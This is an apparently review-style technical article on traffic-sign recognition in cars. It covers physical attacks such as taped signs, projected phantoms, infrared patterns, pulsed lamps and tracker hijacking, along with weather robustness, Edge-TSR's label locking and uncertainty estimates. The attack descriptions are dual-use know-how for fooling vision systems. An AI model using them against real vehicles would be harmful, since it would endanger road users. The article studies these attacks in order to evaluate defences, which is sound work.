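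The tape, by contrast, stays in view for the whole approach, as the stickers on stop signs did. At 35 mph, a car covers 60 metres in 3.8 seconds, so if the sign is readable from that distance, the camera captures about 115 frames of it. If the camera reads 85 in most frames, the false limit wins whether N is 10, 30 or 100. McAfee did not publish the share of frames in which the camera read 85, but the dashboard displayed the result of the whole system, including any step that combined frames.

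A speed limit normally stays in force after the car has passed the sign, so a false 90 that is flashed briefly and accepted in half a second may remain on the display until the next sign. Cars that remember signs therefore make appearing attacks easier, because the attacker has to succeed only once.

Information from sources other than the camera helps against both attacks. Fortune (2020) reported that carmakers were already adding maps with the correct speed limits when McAfee published its test. An up-to-date map that gives the road's limit as 35 mph conflicts with the taped sign in every frame, and also with the projected sign.

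Distance sensors are a less certain defence. The Model X braked for the phantom even though its radar and ultrasonic sensors detected no object there. Nassi and colleagues attribute this to a policy of trusting the camera when in doubt. Nassi warned that a car that ignores everything its other sensors cannot confirm will probably have accidents. Charlie Miller, then a security architect at the driverless-car company Cruise, replied in the WIRED report that lidar would have defeated the billboard attack. The researchers did not test a car with lidar, so his claim rests on how such cars work. It is convincing for a pedestrian projected onto the road, because the image has no depth. A speed limit projected onto a flat roadside board is harder for lidar to rule out, because a real sign is also flat.

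Nassi's team proposed checking the image itself with four small networks that assess a sign's brightness, surface, surroundings and apparent depth. Together, they caught 99.4 percent of phantoms in the team's test images, with no false alarms. Unlike a vote, this check does not depend on how long the phantom lasts, which matters because a phantom can be as permanent as tape. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes a sign hidden in a printed advertisement on a bus or billboard that people overlook but a driver-assistance camera detects.

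### Light that people cannot see

People can see light with wavelengths up to about 760 nanometres, while the silicon sensors in ordinary cameras respond up to about 1,000. A sign lit with near-infrared light can therefore look normal to a driver but have a bright red or magenta patch in the camera image. A filter in front of the sensor blocks this light, but many carmakers leave it out because it makes the camera less sensitive at night. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025) lists the Tesla Model 3 and systems from Mobileye and Mercedes as examples of infrared-sensitive designs.

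Zimmer's team projected infrared patterns onto signs and could target a particular wrong label, such as a speed limit of 50 in place of "stop". In tests at different distances, angles and lighting, the attack's best success rate was 100 percent. It also worked on a camera in a car moving at up to 30 km/h. The attacker must be able to query the classifier and see its output probabilities, which is more access than a passer-by has to a production car.

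Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, used a rotating row of infrared lights instead. It draws a disc or other simple shape in front of the sign, as a sparkler draws a circle when someone swings it in the dark. The camera records the complete shape only if its exposure lasts at least one rotation:

t ≥ 1/f,

where t is the exposure time and f the number of rotations per second. At 50 rotations per second, for example, the exposure has to last 20 milliseconds. Cameras use much shorter exposures in bright daylight, so the attack is limited to dim conditions. When the lights are off, the spinning device is nearly transparent, and the attacker can switch them on for one chosen car.

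The team filmed a stop sign and a German 30 km/h sign for 30 seconds each from 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres, and measured the share of frames with a wrong label. They tested 12 networks, seven of them trained on the German benchmark. One of these, ResNet-50, misread the stop sign in at least 99.7 percent of frames at every distance. The results for the speed-limit sign depended much more on distance. ResNet-50 and a newer network, ConvNeXt small, misread it in 2 to 17 percent of frames at 5 metres and in 77 to 99.5 percent at 10 metres. Some of the other networks misread it in every frame even at 5 metres. The detector Faster R-CNN, by contrast, found the stop sign in every frame in seven of its eight tests.

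Tests with a stationary camera are weak evidence of what happens as a car approaches a sign, so the team also drove towards the 30 km/h sign five times in an indoor car park, from 30 metres away and at no more than 10 km/h. They ran seven networks on each recording. In 28 of the 35 combinations of network and run, the network mislabelled more than half of the frames. A majority vote over the whole approach would not have corrected the errors in most cases, unless they were split among several labels and "30" still had the most votes.

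The false reading lasts as long as the attacker leaves the lights on, so requiring a reading to persist for a minimum time does not stop the attack. A short vote late in the approach may do better than a long one, because several networks recovered at 5 metres. At 50 km/h, the last 5 metres take about a third of a second, or 11 frames, which could be just enough for a ten-frame vote to change to "30". That is too late for a stop sign but early enough for a speed limit, as long as the software has not already locked the wrong label.

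The infrared filter is a much better defence. When the same camera was fitted with one, two networks that had misread every image classified them all correctly. Kühr and colleagues did not test a production car, and the threat to any given car model depends first on whether its camera has the filter.

### Pulses between exposures

Many cameras take several exposures of the same scene in quick succession and merge them into one picture, a technique called high dynamic range (HDR). The short exposure preserves detail in bright areas and the long one in dark areas. The method assumes that the light stays constant in the meantime. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, disrupted it with a pulsed lamp pointed at the camera. The extra light Q that an exposure collects is proportional to

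E ∫ p(t) dt,

where E is the strength of the lamp's light at the camera, p(t) is 1 during a pulse and 0 between pulses, and the integral covers the time the exposure lasts. In one commercial sensor, the three exposures last about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds. The longest can collect several pulses while the shortest misses them all, and the merging software then has to combine pictures that contradict each other.

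The effect varied widely among the seven cameras in the indoor tests. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half of the frames were at least 80 percent darker than under steady light of the same strength. On a Wyze security camera, a third of the frames were that much darker, and the camera switched on its night lighting in all ten trials. Other cameras produced brighter pictures. On one camera without HDR, which merges exposures, more than a quarter of the frames were also at least 50 percent darker, so some of the disturbance comes from strong flashing light rather than HDR.

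The road test used a comma 3X, a windscreen device that runs the driver-assistance program openpilot. The car was parked with the lamp 3 metres straight ahead. A traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23 percent of frames. The speed-limit sign became brighter in every frame, and its contrast with the background increased, despite glare around the lamp. Domeke's team did not measure whether a network misread the sign, so the test shows a degraded picture but does not establish an attack on sign recognition.

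If such an attack did work, it would mostly remove readings, which voting tolerates better than false ones. Losing 23 percent of frames at irregular intervals would usually leave a majority intact, but losing half, as on the iPhone, could prevent one. The team's own remedy discards an exposure that does not fit the others before the camera merges them. In simulated night scenes it identified the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and reduced the median brightness error from 60 to 13 percent. The unoptimised prototype took 109 milliseconds per picture, more than three frame intervals at 30 frames per second.

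The lamp's range also limits how many frames it can spoil. In the simulations, the effect fell sharply beyond about 10 metres and was slight in daylight. A car at 60 km/h covers 10 metres in 0.6 seconds, or 18 frames, and it has usually had several seconds to read the sign before it comes within that range. If it keeps that earlier reading, the spoiled frames need not change the result.

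## Rain, darkness and moving video: the 2026 Edge-TSR trial

Rain or darkness can degrade every frame as a car approaches a sign, and it affects all the signs on a route, not just one chosen by an attacker. Engineers can test for these effects in several ways. Recorded drives in bad weather give realistic pictures, but engineers cannot control how hard it rains or repeat the same approach without the rain. Software can add rain or blur to clear pictures at graded strengths, which allows fair comparisons, but the pictures are only as realistic as the software can make them. On a test track, a whole car can pass the same real sign many times, under sprinklers or after dark. This shows how the car responds as well as how its network classifies the sign, but it is slow and covers few signs.

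### Weather added by software

In *CURE-TSR*, Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) used film-effects software to add 12 kinds of disturbance, each at five levels, to Belgian road video and scenes from a game engine. The disturbances included rain, snow, haze, darkness, blur and lens dirt. They cut out the signs to get about 2.2 million images of 14 types of sign. They then trained several simple classifiers on 7,292 clear images and tested them on 3,334 images for each level of each disturbance.

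Severe blur and overexposure lowered the accuracy of every classifier by at least 27 percent. Much of the accuracy loss from rain occurred at the mildest level, because the simulated drops already covered a good part of the sign. Darkness lowered accuracy by a few percent at most.

That last result is misleading about night driving. The classifiers rescaled the brightness of each image before reading it, which largely undoes darkening by software. A real night also adds headlight glare, sensor noise and motion blur. *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (Mishra and Lone, 2025) tested networks on real night scenes from India. One network, YOLO-TS, had an mAP@50 of 5 percent at night after training on daytime images and 92 percent after training on night images. Given cropped signs, it labelled 72 percent correctly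 after daytime training and 97 percent after night training. The daytime images came from another dataset, so differences between cameras may explain part of the gap, but darkness clearly does more harm than the CURE-TSR figures suggest.

*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) warns that the same level does not mean the same difficulty for different disturbances. The steps within one disturbance can also be uneven. In *RESBev* (2026), a test of driving cameras, the three levels of darkness multiply the brightness by 0.85, 0.325 and 0.3, so the second and third are almost the same. Knowing that a network copes with "level 3 fog" is therefore of little use in assessing a car's operational design domain until somebody converts the level into visibility in metres.

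*Traffic Signs in the Wild* (2018) describes a student competition to detect signs in the videos that the CURE-TSR images came from. For *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026), Zhao, Qi and colleagues collected more than a million images in 454 categories from other datasets and the internet. But their "low-clarity" test consists of signs smaller than 30 by 30 pixels and does not grade weather conditions.

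*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds glare, fog, motion blur and lens dirt to driving images. Its formula for fog is

I′ = (1 − α)I + 255·α·M,

where I is the original brightness of a pixel, from 0 to 255, M is a patchy mask with values between 0 and 1, and α is the opacity, which the software draws at random between 0.4 and 0.8 for each image. With α = 0.8, the contrast between the letters and the background of a stop sign falls to about a fifth, whether the sign is 10 or 100 metres away. In uniform real fog, contrast falls exponentially with distance. Fog that leaves a fifth of the contrast at 100 metres leaves 45 percent at 50 metres and 67 percent at 25, so the later frames of an approach are better than the earlier ones. Drawing a new opacity for each image removes this pattern. That is acceptable for testing single images, but it can't show how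 much a car gains by combining frames.

Weather also affects how reliable a system's confidence scores are. *From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested a small network on the CURE-TSR images. After ordinary training, the network labelled 57.9 percent of images correctly in the heaviest rain. The best result, 70.2 percent, came from training on clear images to which a second network had added realistic rain, chosen to be as difficult as possible for the first. Adding moderate rain worked better for this training than adding the heaviest rain.

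A network trained with AugMix, a method that mixes generic distortions into the training images, read only 29.7 percent of signs correctly in the heaviest rain. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 54.6 percentage points. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 84 percent. A system that treats confidence as evidence, as Edge-TSR does, could therefore accept many wrong readings in heavy rain.

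### Four recordings from Indian roads

Mishra and colleagues tested Edge-TSR on video from real roads, with no weather effects added. They drove at night in and around a city in northern India with an action camera behind the windscreen, and marked the signs by hand in 50,732 frames, or about 28 minutes of video. One recording includes signs with unfamiliar shapes or materials, and sign types outside the 41 classes the system can recognise.

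| Recording | Frames | Marked signs | mAP@50 (%) | Found and named correctly (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Busy city streets | 27,030 | 53,231 | 73.1 | 75.3 |
| Rain | 12,247 | 6,168 | 61.2 | 68.6 |
| Unlit rural roads | 7,042 | 1,127 | 56.6 | 62.1 |
| Unfamiliar signs | 4,413 | 2,181 | 59.4 | 37.1 |

The causes of failure differed by condition. On unlit roads, the detector missed many signs, but the classifier usually labelled those it received correctly, because headlights brighten reflective signs even in complete darkness. With unfamiliar signs, the classifier was the weaker part. It has to choose one of 41 labels, and instead of "unknown" it often chose another with high confidence. In rain, the system found and named about the same share of signs in an average class as it did in the city, but the average precision of its labels fell from 75 to 54 percent. Mishra and colleagues attribute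 the steady share to label locking, which kept earlier readings while raindrops obscured the view.

The number of marked signs overstates the evidence because each physical sign is counted again in every frame. The 1,127 marks from the rural roads add up to about 38 seconds of sign visibility at 30 frames per second. If each sign was in view for two to three seconds, the result comes from only 13 to 19 signs, and one hard-to-recognize sign could change it by several percentage points.

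The labels are also coarser than a car needs. The training images come from Mishra and Lone's dataset, which groups speed-limit signs into a single "speed" class. A correct label therefore indicates that a speed-limit sign is present, but not whether the limit is 30 or 80. Misreading a taped 35 sign as 85, as happened in McAfee's test, would count as correct here.

### From selected stills to every frame

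The three other systems the team tested for comparison scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower in mAP@50 on video than on stills from Mishra and Lone's dataset. The video was apparently the city recording, which was the easiest for Edge-TSR. YOLO-LLTS fell from 90.0 to 60.5 percent, YOLO-TS from 90.8 to 70.5 and LENS-Net from 92.6 to 65.7. LENS-Net was the best of the three on stills but came second on video.

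Much of the loss probably comes from how Mishra and Lone chose the stills. They took one frame per second from their footage and discarded those with too much glare or blur to discern any sign, but a car has to process those frames too. The video test was also easier than it could have been, because the annotators left out signs too small to make out.

The video results may also be better than they would be on roads in another town, because the networks may have trained on pictures of the same physical signs. In their conclusion, Mishra and colleagues describe the test recordings as the source videos of the dataset. This overlap is uncertain, however, because the descriptions of the recordings and the dataset list different action cameras.

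### How five readings become one label

Edge-TSR runs its detector on every third frame and carries the last box and label forward through the two frames in between. A tracker called ByteTrack links each new box to earlier boxes of the same sign and gives the series, called a track, an identity number.

Each time the detector finds the sign, the classifier gives it a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. The software stores the last five readings for that track, adds up the confidences for each label, and chooses the label with the highest total. This is a majority vote weighted by confidence.

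The winning label c locks when it meets two conditions:

n(c) ≥ 3 and s(c) > 0.6,

where n(c) is the number of times it occurs among the five readings and s(c) is the average confidence of those readings. From then on, the system reports c whatever the next reading is. A different label d replaces it only if

n(d) ≥ 3 and s(d) > s(c) + 0.05.

Readings of "unknown" cannot replace a real label. If the locked label is "unknown", two readings of a real label are enough to replace it, provided that label has the majority.

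The following invented example shows a stop sign on a wet night. The eight readings come from every third frame, so at 30 frames per second they are a tenth of a second apart.

| Reading | Label and confidence | Totals for "stop" / "no entry" | Reported label |
|---:|---|---:|---|
| 1 | no entry, 0.55 | 0 / 0.55 | no entry |
| 2 | stop, 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.55 | no entry |
| 3 | stop, 0.70 | 1.20 / 0.55 | stop |
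| 4 | unknown, 0.40 | 1.20 / 0.55 | stop |
| 5 | stop, 0.75 | 1.95 / 0.55 | stop, now locked |
| 6 | no entry, 0.80 | 1.95 / 0.80 | stop, locked |
| 7 | no entry, 0.72 | 1.45 / 1.52 | stop, locked |
| 8 | stop, 0.85 | 1.60 / 1.52 | stop, locked |

At the fifth reading, "stop" has occurred three times with an average confidence of 0.65, so it locks. A car at 50 km/h travels 5.6 metres in the 0.4 seconds between the first reading and the lock. At the seventh reading, "no entry" has the higher total, and a vote without a lock would change the label. The lock prevents this because "no entry" has occurred only twice.

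If the eighth reading had instead been "no entry" with a confidence of 0.70, that label would have had three readings with an average of 0.74. If the software compares this with the average stored when "stop" locked, "no entry" needs more than 0.70 to replace it, so the system would switch from the right answer to the wrong one. If "stop" had locked with an average of 0.70, "no entry" would have needed more than 0.75, and the lock would have held.

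### What the lock added

The team switched off parts of the method in turn to find out which ones helped. Without memory, reading each frame separately, Edge-TSR found and correctly named 64.75 percent of the marked signs. The complete method reached 75.33 percent. A sign's label changed between successive observations 2.23 percent of the time with voting alone, and 0.69 percent of the time with the complete method.

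Voting without a lock reached 65.17 percent, less than half a point better than using no memory. A vote over five readings corrects isolated errors, so many of the errors probably came in longer runs. The lock can keep a label from a few good frames through a run of errors long enough to fill the voting window. Locking the first confident reading without a vote reached 62.64 percent, worse than using no memory, because early mistakes stayed in place. The vote is therefore useful mainly for choosing which label to lock.

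The reported gain is more precise than the evidence supports. The team chose the thresholds and measured the gain on the same city recording, so the settings may suit its signs better than others. The score also counts frames rather than signs, so one correct lock on a sign that stays in view while the car waits in traffic can add hundreds of correct frames. The number of physical signs the method helped recognize correctly is unknown.

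The system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 78.3 percent when it read every frame and 80.5 percent when it read every third frame. One likely reason is that five consecutive frames span only 0.13 seconds, so a single bump or burst of glare can spoil them all, while five readings three frames apart span 0.4 seconds. Performance fell when the system read less often than that, because signs moved too far between readings for the tracker to link them. With one reading every 30 frames, the score was 28.5 percent.

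### Fifty-five minutes on the road

Mishra and colleagues then fixed the computer and a webcam to a dashboard and drove 26 km in 55 minutes, at up to 71 km/h. The system made 10,371 recognition decisions and averaged 16.18 frames per second, just above the team's minimum of 15. The same computer had processed 31.63 frames per second on recorded video. Its graphics processor stayed below 51°C, so heat did not slow it down.

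Nobody annotated the signs along this route, so the drive provides no accuracy figure. It does show that a small computer can run the whole method in a moving car for nearly an hour. The system did not control the car, so the drive can't show whether a correct label would have arrived in time for the car to brake.

At 16 frames per second, reading every third frame gives about five readings a second, so a car at 71 km/h travels nearly 4 metres between readings. A lock needs at least three readings, so the car travels more than 7 metres from the first reading to the earliest possible lock. That is a short distance for a sign that is in view for 50 metres, but the team saw a few cases at high speed where a sign left the picture before the system had enough readings.

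The system also slows down when a frame contains many signs, which an average frame rate does not show. The classifier reads signs one after another, and each adds about 20 milliseconds. In the tests on recorded video, a frame with 11 signs took about 259 milliseconds to process, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 3.6 metres. The system is therefore slowest at busy junctions, where a missed sign matters most.

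### When the wrong label locks

The lock cannot distinguish a correct label from a consistent mistake. Three wrong readings out of five are enough to lock a wrong label if their average confidence is above 0.6. Mishra and colleagues report that the classifier called a decorative blue roadside board a direction sign with 89 percent confidence. If that label locked at 0.89, a different label would need an average confidence above 0.94 to replace it.

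A label that locks at a confidence of 0.95 or more could never be corrected, because its replacement would need an average confidence above 1. The car could then read the sign correctly in every remaining frame and still report the wrong label until the tracker lost the sign. Overconfident networks make this more likely, and so does taking the first readings from far away, where the sign appears smallest. In the infrared test by Kühr's team, for example, a wrong label locked at 10 metres could persist even though several networks recovered at 5 metres. Capping the stored confidence would keep correction possible, and giving more weight to close readings might also help.

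The trial included no deliberate attacks, so all its accuracy figures describe natural conditions. The system has a "tampered" class for broken, vandalised or papered-over signs, but that label carries no instruction to stop. On the road, the stickers from Eykholt's team produced the attacker's label in about 85 percent of frames. If the trial's classifier were equally vulnerable, the attacker's label would usually fill at least three of the five places in the window, and the lock would then keep that label despite an occasional correct reading.

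An attacker can also target the tracker. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), a different team from the designers of the FTE patterns, studied trackers that follow other vehicles. Such a tracker starts a track only after the detector has found an object in several successive frames, and deletes it only after the object has been missing for much longer. The team used the recommended settings for a 30-frame-per-second camera, which are 6 frames to start a track and 60 to delete it. Hiding a tracked object briefly therefore achieves little, because the track survives.

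Their attack, tracker hijacking, moves the track away from the object. A pattern on the back of a car makes the detector miss the true box and report a false one slightly to the side. The tracker matches the false box to the car's track because it overlaps the predicted position, and estimates that the car is moving sideways. When the true box returns, it no longer matches the predicted position. The old track can then keep drifting for up to two seconds, while the real car has no track until the detector has found it in six more frames.

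On 20 hand-picked video clips, hijacking needed two to three frames on average. With three frames under attack, it succeeded nearly every time, while an attack that only hid the object succeeded at most 25 percent of the time. The team altered the video digitally and knew the detector's internal workings. They did not print a pattern or try the attack on signs. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021) later extended this kind of attack to pedestrians.

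Edge-TSR depends on its tracker in a similar way, because it stores the five readings and the lock under the track's identity number. If an attacker broke the track of a stop sign, the sign would get a new number with no stored readings, and a correct lock would be lost. A wrong lock would be lost too, so a break in the track can occasionally help.

Jia and colleagues also argued that an attack that only hides an object must succeed in more than 98 percent of frames, because it must hide the object for 60 frames in a row. This requirement would rule out the stop-sign stickers of the time, but it applies only to an object that already has a track. A sticker is on the sign from the start, so it only has to stop the detector from finding the sign six frames in a row. The SIB sticker, which hid the sign in 72 percent of frames at 30 km/h, could prevent a track from starting if the remaining detections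 were evenly spread. If those detections all came at the end, the track would start too late for gentle braking.

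## Voting over ten frames and estimating the chance of error

When a car locks a wrong label, its output doesn't show the mistake. With a reliable estimate of the chance of error, the car could slow down or rely on its map whenever that chance was high. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering research institute, built such an estimate in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*. They also measured how much a plain majority vote over successive frames reduces errors. Their vote doesn't lock a label, so the result shows the effect of the extra frames alone.

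### Ten frames from each approach

The training images of the German benchmark, unlike its test images, are in the order they were taken. They show 1,307 approaches to a sign, each in 29 or 30 images taken as the car came closer. Groß's team randomly split the approaches into 522 for training, 392 for calibration and 392 for testing. All the images of one approach stayed in the same group, so the network was not tested on approaches it had trained on.

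The original pictures come from daytime drives, so the team used software to add nine quality problems: rain, darkness, haze, natural backlight, artificial backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, a steamed-up lens and motion blur. To combine these realistically, they matched historical records from the German weather service with street locations from OpenStreetMap, which gave 2.7 million plausible situations. They made 28 versions of every calibration and test approach, each in a randomly drawn situation.

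Most of the problems stay the same as the vehicle approaches a sign. Only motion blur and artificial backlight can change from one frame to the next. This is realistic, and it makes the test harder for the voting method.

The team took a run of ten images from each version, starting at a random point so that the sign's distance would not bias the estimates. The test set therefore has 10,976 runs, but they show only 392 different approaches.

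### What the vote corrected

The vote picks the most frequent label so far in the run, or the most recent of the tied labels if there is a tie. It can't help in the first two frames, because if the two readings disagree, they tie and the vote picks the newer one. From the third frame on, the vote was more accurate than the network alone. The network misread 7.89 percent of the images in these runs, while the vote's error rate averaged 5.57 percent over all ten positions and was 3.69 percent at the tenth.

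The average is the fairer measure of what voting adds because it compares the same frames with and without the vote. It shows a reduction of 29 percent. The figure for the tenth frame also reflects the car's movement, since the sign is larger by then and the network alone makes fewer mistakes. Comparing 3.69 with 7.89 percent therefore attributes to voting some of the improvement that comes from being closer to the sign.

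### Errors that repeat

If every frame had the same error rate p and errors were independent, the chance that six or more of ten frames are wrong would be

P = Σ C(10, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 6 to 10,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of ten. With p = 0.0789, P is about 0.004 percent, or one run in 26,000. Counting every five–five split as an error too would raise it to 0.055 percent. The vote's actual error rate at the tenth frame was nearly 70 times higher than that.

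The reason is that errors cluster in difficult approaches. Suppose that in 3.7 percent of approaches the sign is so dirty or the rain so heavy that the network misreads 90 percent of the frames, while in all the others it misreads 4.7 percent. The overall error rate per frame is then still 7.9 percent. But the vote is wrong in nearly all the difficult approaches and almost none of the others, so it fails about 3.7 percent of the time, as in the study. If the network misreads one frame in an approach, the chance that it also misreads any given other frame in that approach is 41 percent.

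These two groups are invented, and real approaches vary more gradually, but the example shows why more frames may not help. With 100 frames instead of ten, the vote would still fail in the same 3.7 percent of approaches. Groß and colleagues saw no levelling off after ten frames and expect longer runs to do better. They may be right when the extra frames show the sign from closer up, but frames that are no clearer than the earlier ones add little.

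Voting can also make a wrong label more likely. The stickers from Eykholt's team produced the attacker's label in about 85 percent of frames on the road. If those frames had been independent, a vote over ten of them would have given that label about 99 percent of the time.

Trick and Rothkopf (2021), in *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation*, worked out how certain one should be after combining correlated classifiers. Combining them should reduce uncertainty less as their correlation rises, and not at all when the correlation is 1. They studied several classifiers, but the same reasoning applies to one network's readings of several frames.

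### Product, minimum and maximum

Suppose that each frame i comes with an estimate uᵢ of the chance that its label is wrong. Groß's team compared three simple ways to turn these into one estimate for the vote:

- product: u₁ · u₂ · … · uₙ
- minimum: the smallest uᵢ so far
- maximum: the largest uᵢ so far

Multiplying the uncertainties of the individual frames assumes that their errors are independent. For ten frames with an uncertainty of 7.89 percent each, the product is about one in 100 billion. Even if the frames were independent, this would be the chance that all ten labels are wrong, but six wrong labels can be enough to make the vote wrong. In the test, the product underestimated the chance of error at almost every level of certainty.

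Using the smallest of the ten estimates avoids the independence assumption and works well if no estimate is ever too low. But the estimates come from limited data, so some will be too low by chance, and taking the smallest tends to select those. If each estimate had an independent 1 percent chance of being too low, the chance that at least one was too low would be nearly 10 percent.

If the maximum is used instead, one blurred frame at the start keeps the combined uncertainty high for the rest of the approach, however clear the later frames are. Overconfidence is then rare, but a car that slows down or hands control to the driver whenever uncertainty is high would do so far too often.

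### A decision tree outside the network

Neural networks output a confidence score, but it is often too high. Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, proposed leaving the network unchanged and estimating its error rate from outside. Their uncertainty wrapper measures the conditions in which the camera took the picture and looks up how often the network has been wrong in similar conditions.

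Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe how the wrapper estimates the chance of error. It first measures each quality problem. For rain, it uses a rain sensor or a second network trained to recognise rain. A decision tree then sorts the image into a group by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the rain is above a certain intensity. The developers train the tree on one set of images and use another set to count the sign-recognition network's errors in each group. A separate part of the wrapper checks whether the car is within its intended scope, for example by comparing its GPS position with the borders of Germany.

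Kläs and Jöckel, in *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, illustrate the wrapper's output with three cases in which the network reads a speed limit of 50. The wrapper's upper limits on the chance of error in these cases are 0.2, 1.7 and 100 percent. A limit of 100 percent offers no assurance that the reading is correct.

The wrapper reports an upper bound instead of the observed error rate because a small group may have few errors by luck. Groß and colleagues chose a confidence level of 99.9 percent and required at least 200 calibration images in each group. For a group of n independent images without a single error, the bound u follows from

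(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.001.

When n = 200, u is 3.4 percent even if the network reads every image correctly, so a small group cannot have a low bound. A bound of 0.72 percent requires about 956 independent images without an error, or a larger group with a few errors.

Engineers can read the tree and check whether its groups make sense, which they can't do with the network's internal weights. But a tiny change can move an image into a different group. In a pedestrian-detection example from Gerber (2022), increasing the distance from 11.450 to 11.451 raises the estimated uncertainty from 16 to 43 percent. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs tried five methods that soften these jumps. Random forests, which average many trees, did best, but they take longer to run and are harder to interpret.

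### Four features from earlier frames

The original wrapper processes one frame at a time. For the time-aware version, Groß's team added a memory of the current approach to a sign and gave the tree four more features. The table shows these features' values for five invented readings of a sign: "stop", "stop", "no entry", "stop" and "stop", with uncertainties of 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05.

| Feature | What it measures | Example |
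|---|---|---:|
| Ratio | Share of readings that agree with the vote | 0.8 |
| Length | Number of readings so far | 5 |
| Size | Number of different labels so far | 2 |
| Cumulative certainty | Sum of 1 − uᵢ over the readings that agree with the vote | 3.7 |

The tree can now distinguish a vote of ten to nil from one of six to four. The developers estimate the chance of error by counting how often votes of each kind were wrong in the calibration data, so they do not need to assume that the frames are independent. This count includes errors that persist through a whole approach.

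The software clears the memory when a new sign comes into view, so this method depends on tracking as much as a label lock does. The boundaries between approaches were known in advance in the study, but a tracker on the road that confused two neighbouring signs would mix their readings.

### How good the estimates were

The team graded the estimates with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the estimated chance of error and what happened:

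BS = (1/N) · Σ (uᵢ − eᵢ)²,

where eᵢ is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. Lower scores are better. An estimate of 1 percent adds almost nothing to the sum if the label is right, but 0.98 if it is wrong. The overconfidence column shows the part of the score that comes from estimates below the actual error rate.

| Label and estimate | Brier score | Overconfidence (millionths) |
|---|---:|---:|
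| Single frame, original wrapper | 0.0661 | 7 |
| Vote, original wrapper | 0.0498 | 39 |
| Vote, product | 0.0490 | 5,600 |
| Vote, minimum | 0.0481 | 180 |
| Vote, maximum | 0.0588 | 0.5 |
| Vote, time-aware wrapper | 0.0356 | 0 |

The score fell from 0.0661 to 0.0356 partly because the vote makes fewer mistakes and partly because the estimates are better. Always giving the average error rate p as the estimate would score p(1 − p), which is 0.0727 for single frames and 0.0526 for the vote. To judge the estimates alone, it is therefore better to compare them with 0.0526. The original wrapper scores 5 percent below that, and the time-aware wrapper 32 percent below.

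The product has a slightly better Brier score than the original wrapper even though its overconfidence is more than 140 times as high. Groß and colleagues therefore warn against relying on the Brier score alone. For a car, underestimating the chance of error is much more dangerous than overestimating it, but the score penalises both equally.

The ratio accounted for most of the improvement. Adding it alone lowered the score from 0.0498 to 0.0370, and adding both the ratio and cumulative certainty lowered it to 0.0356, the same as using all four features. Adding length alone did not lower the score, which makes sense because ten readings support a result only if they agree.

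### What a bound of 0.72 percent is worth

The time-aware wrapper could put the chance of error at no more than 0.72 percent for 65.9 percent of cases. The original wrapper's lowest bound was more than twice as high and applied to about half as many cases.

The vote was still wrong in 5.57 percent of all cases. If the bound holds, the trusted cases account for less than half a percentage point of that. The rest must come from the other 34.1 percent of cases, where about 15 percent of the labels are wrong. Separating the two groups is useful if the car can respond safely to the doubtful cases, for example by slowing down or waiting for more frames.

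The trusted readings are not safe enough on their own for a driverless car. If a car passes 100 signs a day and the wrapper marks 66 of the readings as trusted, an error bound of 0.72 percent allows about one trusted misreading every two days. Many of these would be harmless, but the study did not distinguish between a misread parking sign and a misread stop sign.

The 99.9 percent confidence is also open to doubt. The calibration set contains 109,760 images, but they come from only 392 approaches, each in 28 versions of ten frames. A faded sign may cause errors in many of its 280 images, so those images are not independent evidence. If each approach counted only once, even 392 approaches without an error could not support an upper bound on the error probability below 1.7 percent at that confidence. The evidence is stronger than 392 independent images would provide but weaker than 109,760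 would. Adding more physical signs to the calibration set would strengthen it more than simulating more weather.

### A different network for each frame

Another way to make the frames less dependent is to change the network that reads them. A deep ensemble consists of several networks of the same design that start training from different random weights. Averaging their outputs usually gives better labels and more realistic confidence, but five networks need five times as much computation. Meding, Bodin and colleagues, in *You can have your ensemble and run it too*, avoided this by running only one network on each frame and taking turns. They call the method Deep Ensembles Spread Over Time (DESOT). Its output for a label c is

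p(c) = (1/T) · Σ p_σ(t)(c | xₜ),

where xₜ is frame t, T is the number of frames and σ(t) is the network whose turn it is. With five networks and 11 frames, each network reads two or three frames.

Meding's team, most of whom worked at the driving-software company Zenseact, tested this on real recordings from several European countries. They tracked about 30,000 signs back through the ten previous frames. At 15 frames per second, each run covers two thirds of a second. They also tested 625 runs with rare signs, those of types with at most 500 training examples.

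| Method | Correct, all signs (%) | Correct, rare signs (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| One network, one frame | 94.85 | 87.42 |
| One network, 11 frames | 97.34 | 87.70 |
| DESOT, five networks in turn | 97.60 | 89.53 |
| Five networks on every frame | 97.64 | 89.41 |

Combining frames with a single network removed almost half of the errors. Having the networks take turns removed a tenth of the remaining errors and did practically as well as the full ensemble, with a fifth of the computation. The comparison with one frame somewhat overstates the benefit of the combined methods, because that frame was chosen at random from the run instead of being the last and clearest. The master's thesis behind the method, *Predictive Performance and Calibration of Deep Ensembles Spread Over Time* (Bodin and Meding, 2023), concluded from a comparison with the last frames that the quality of the images matters more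 than their number.

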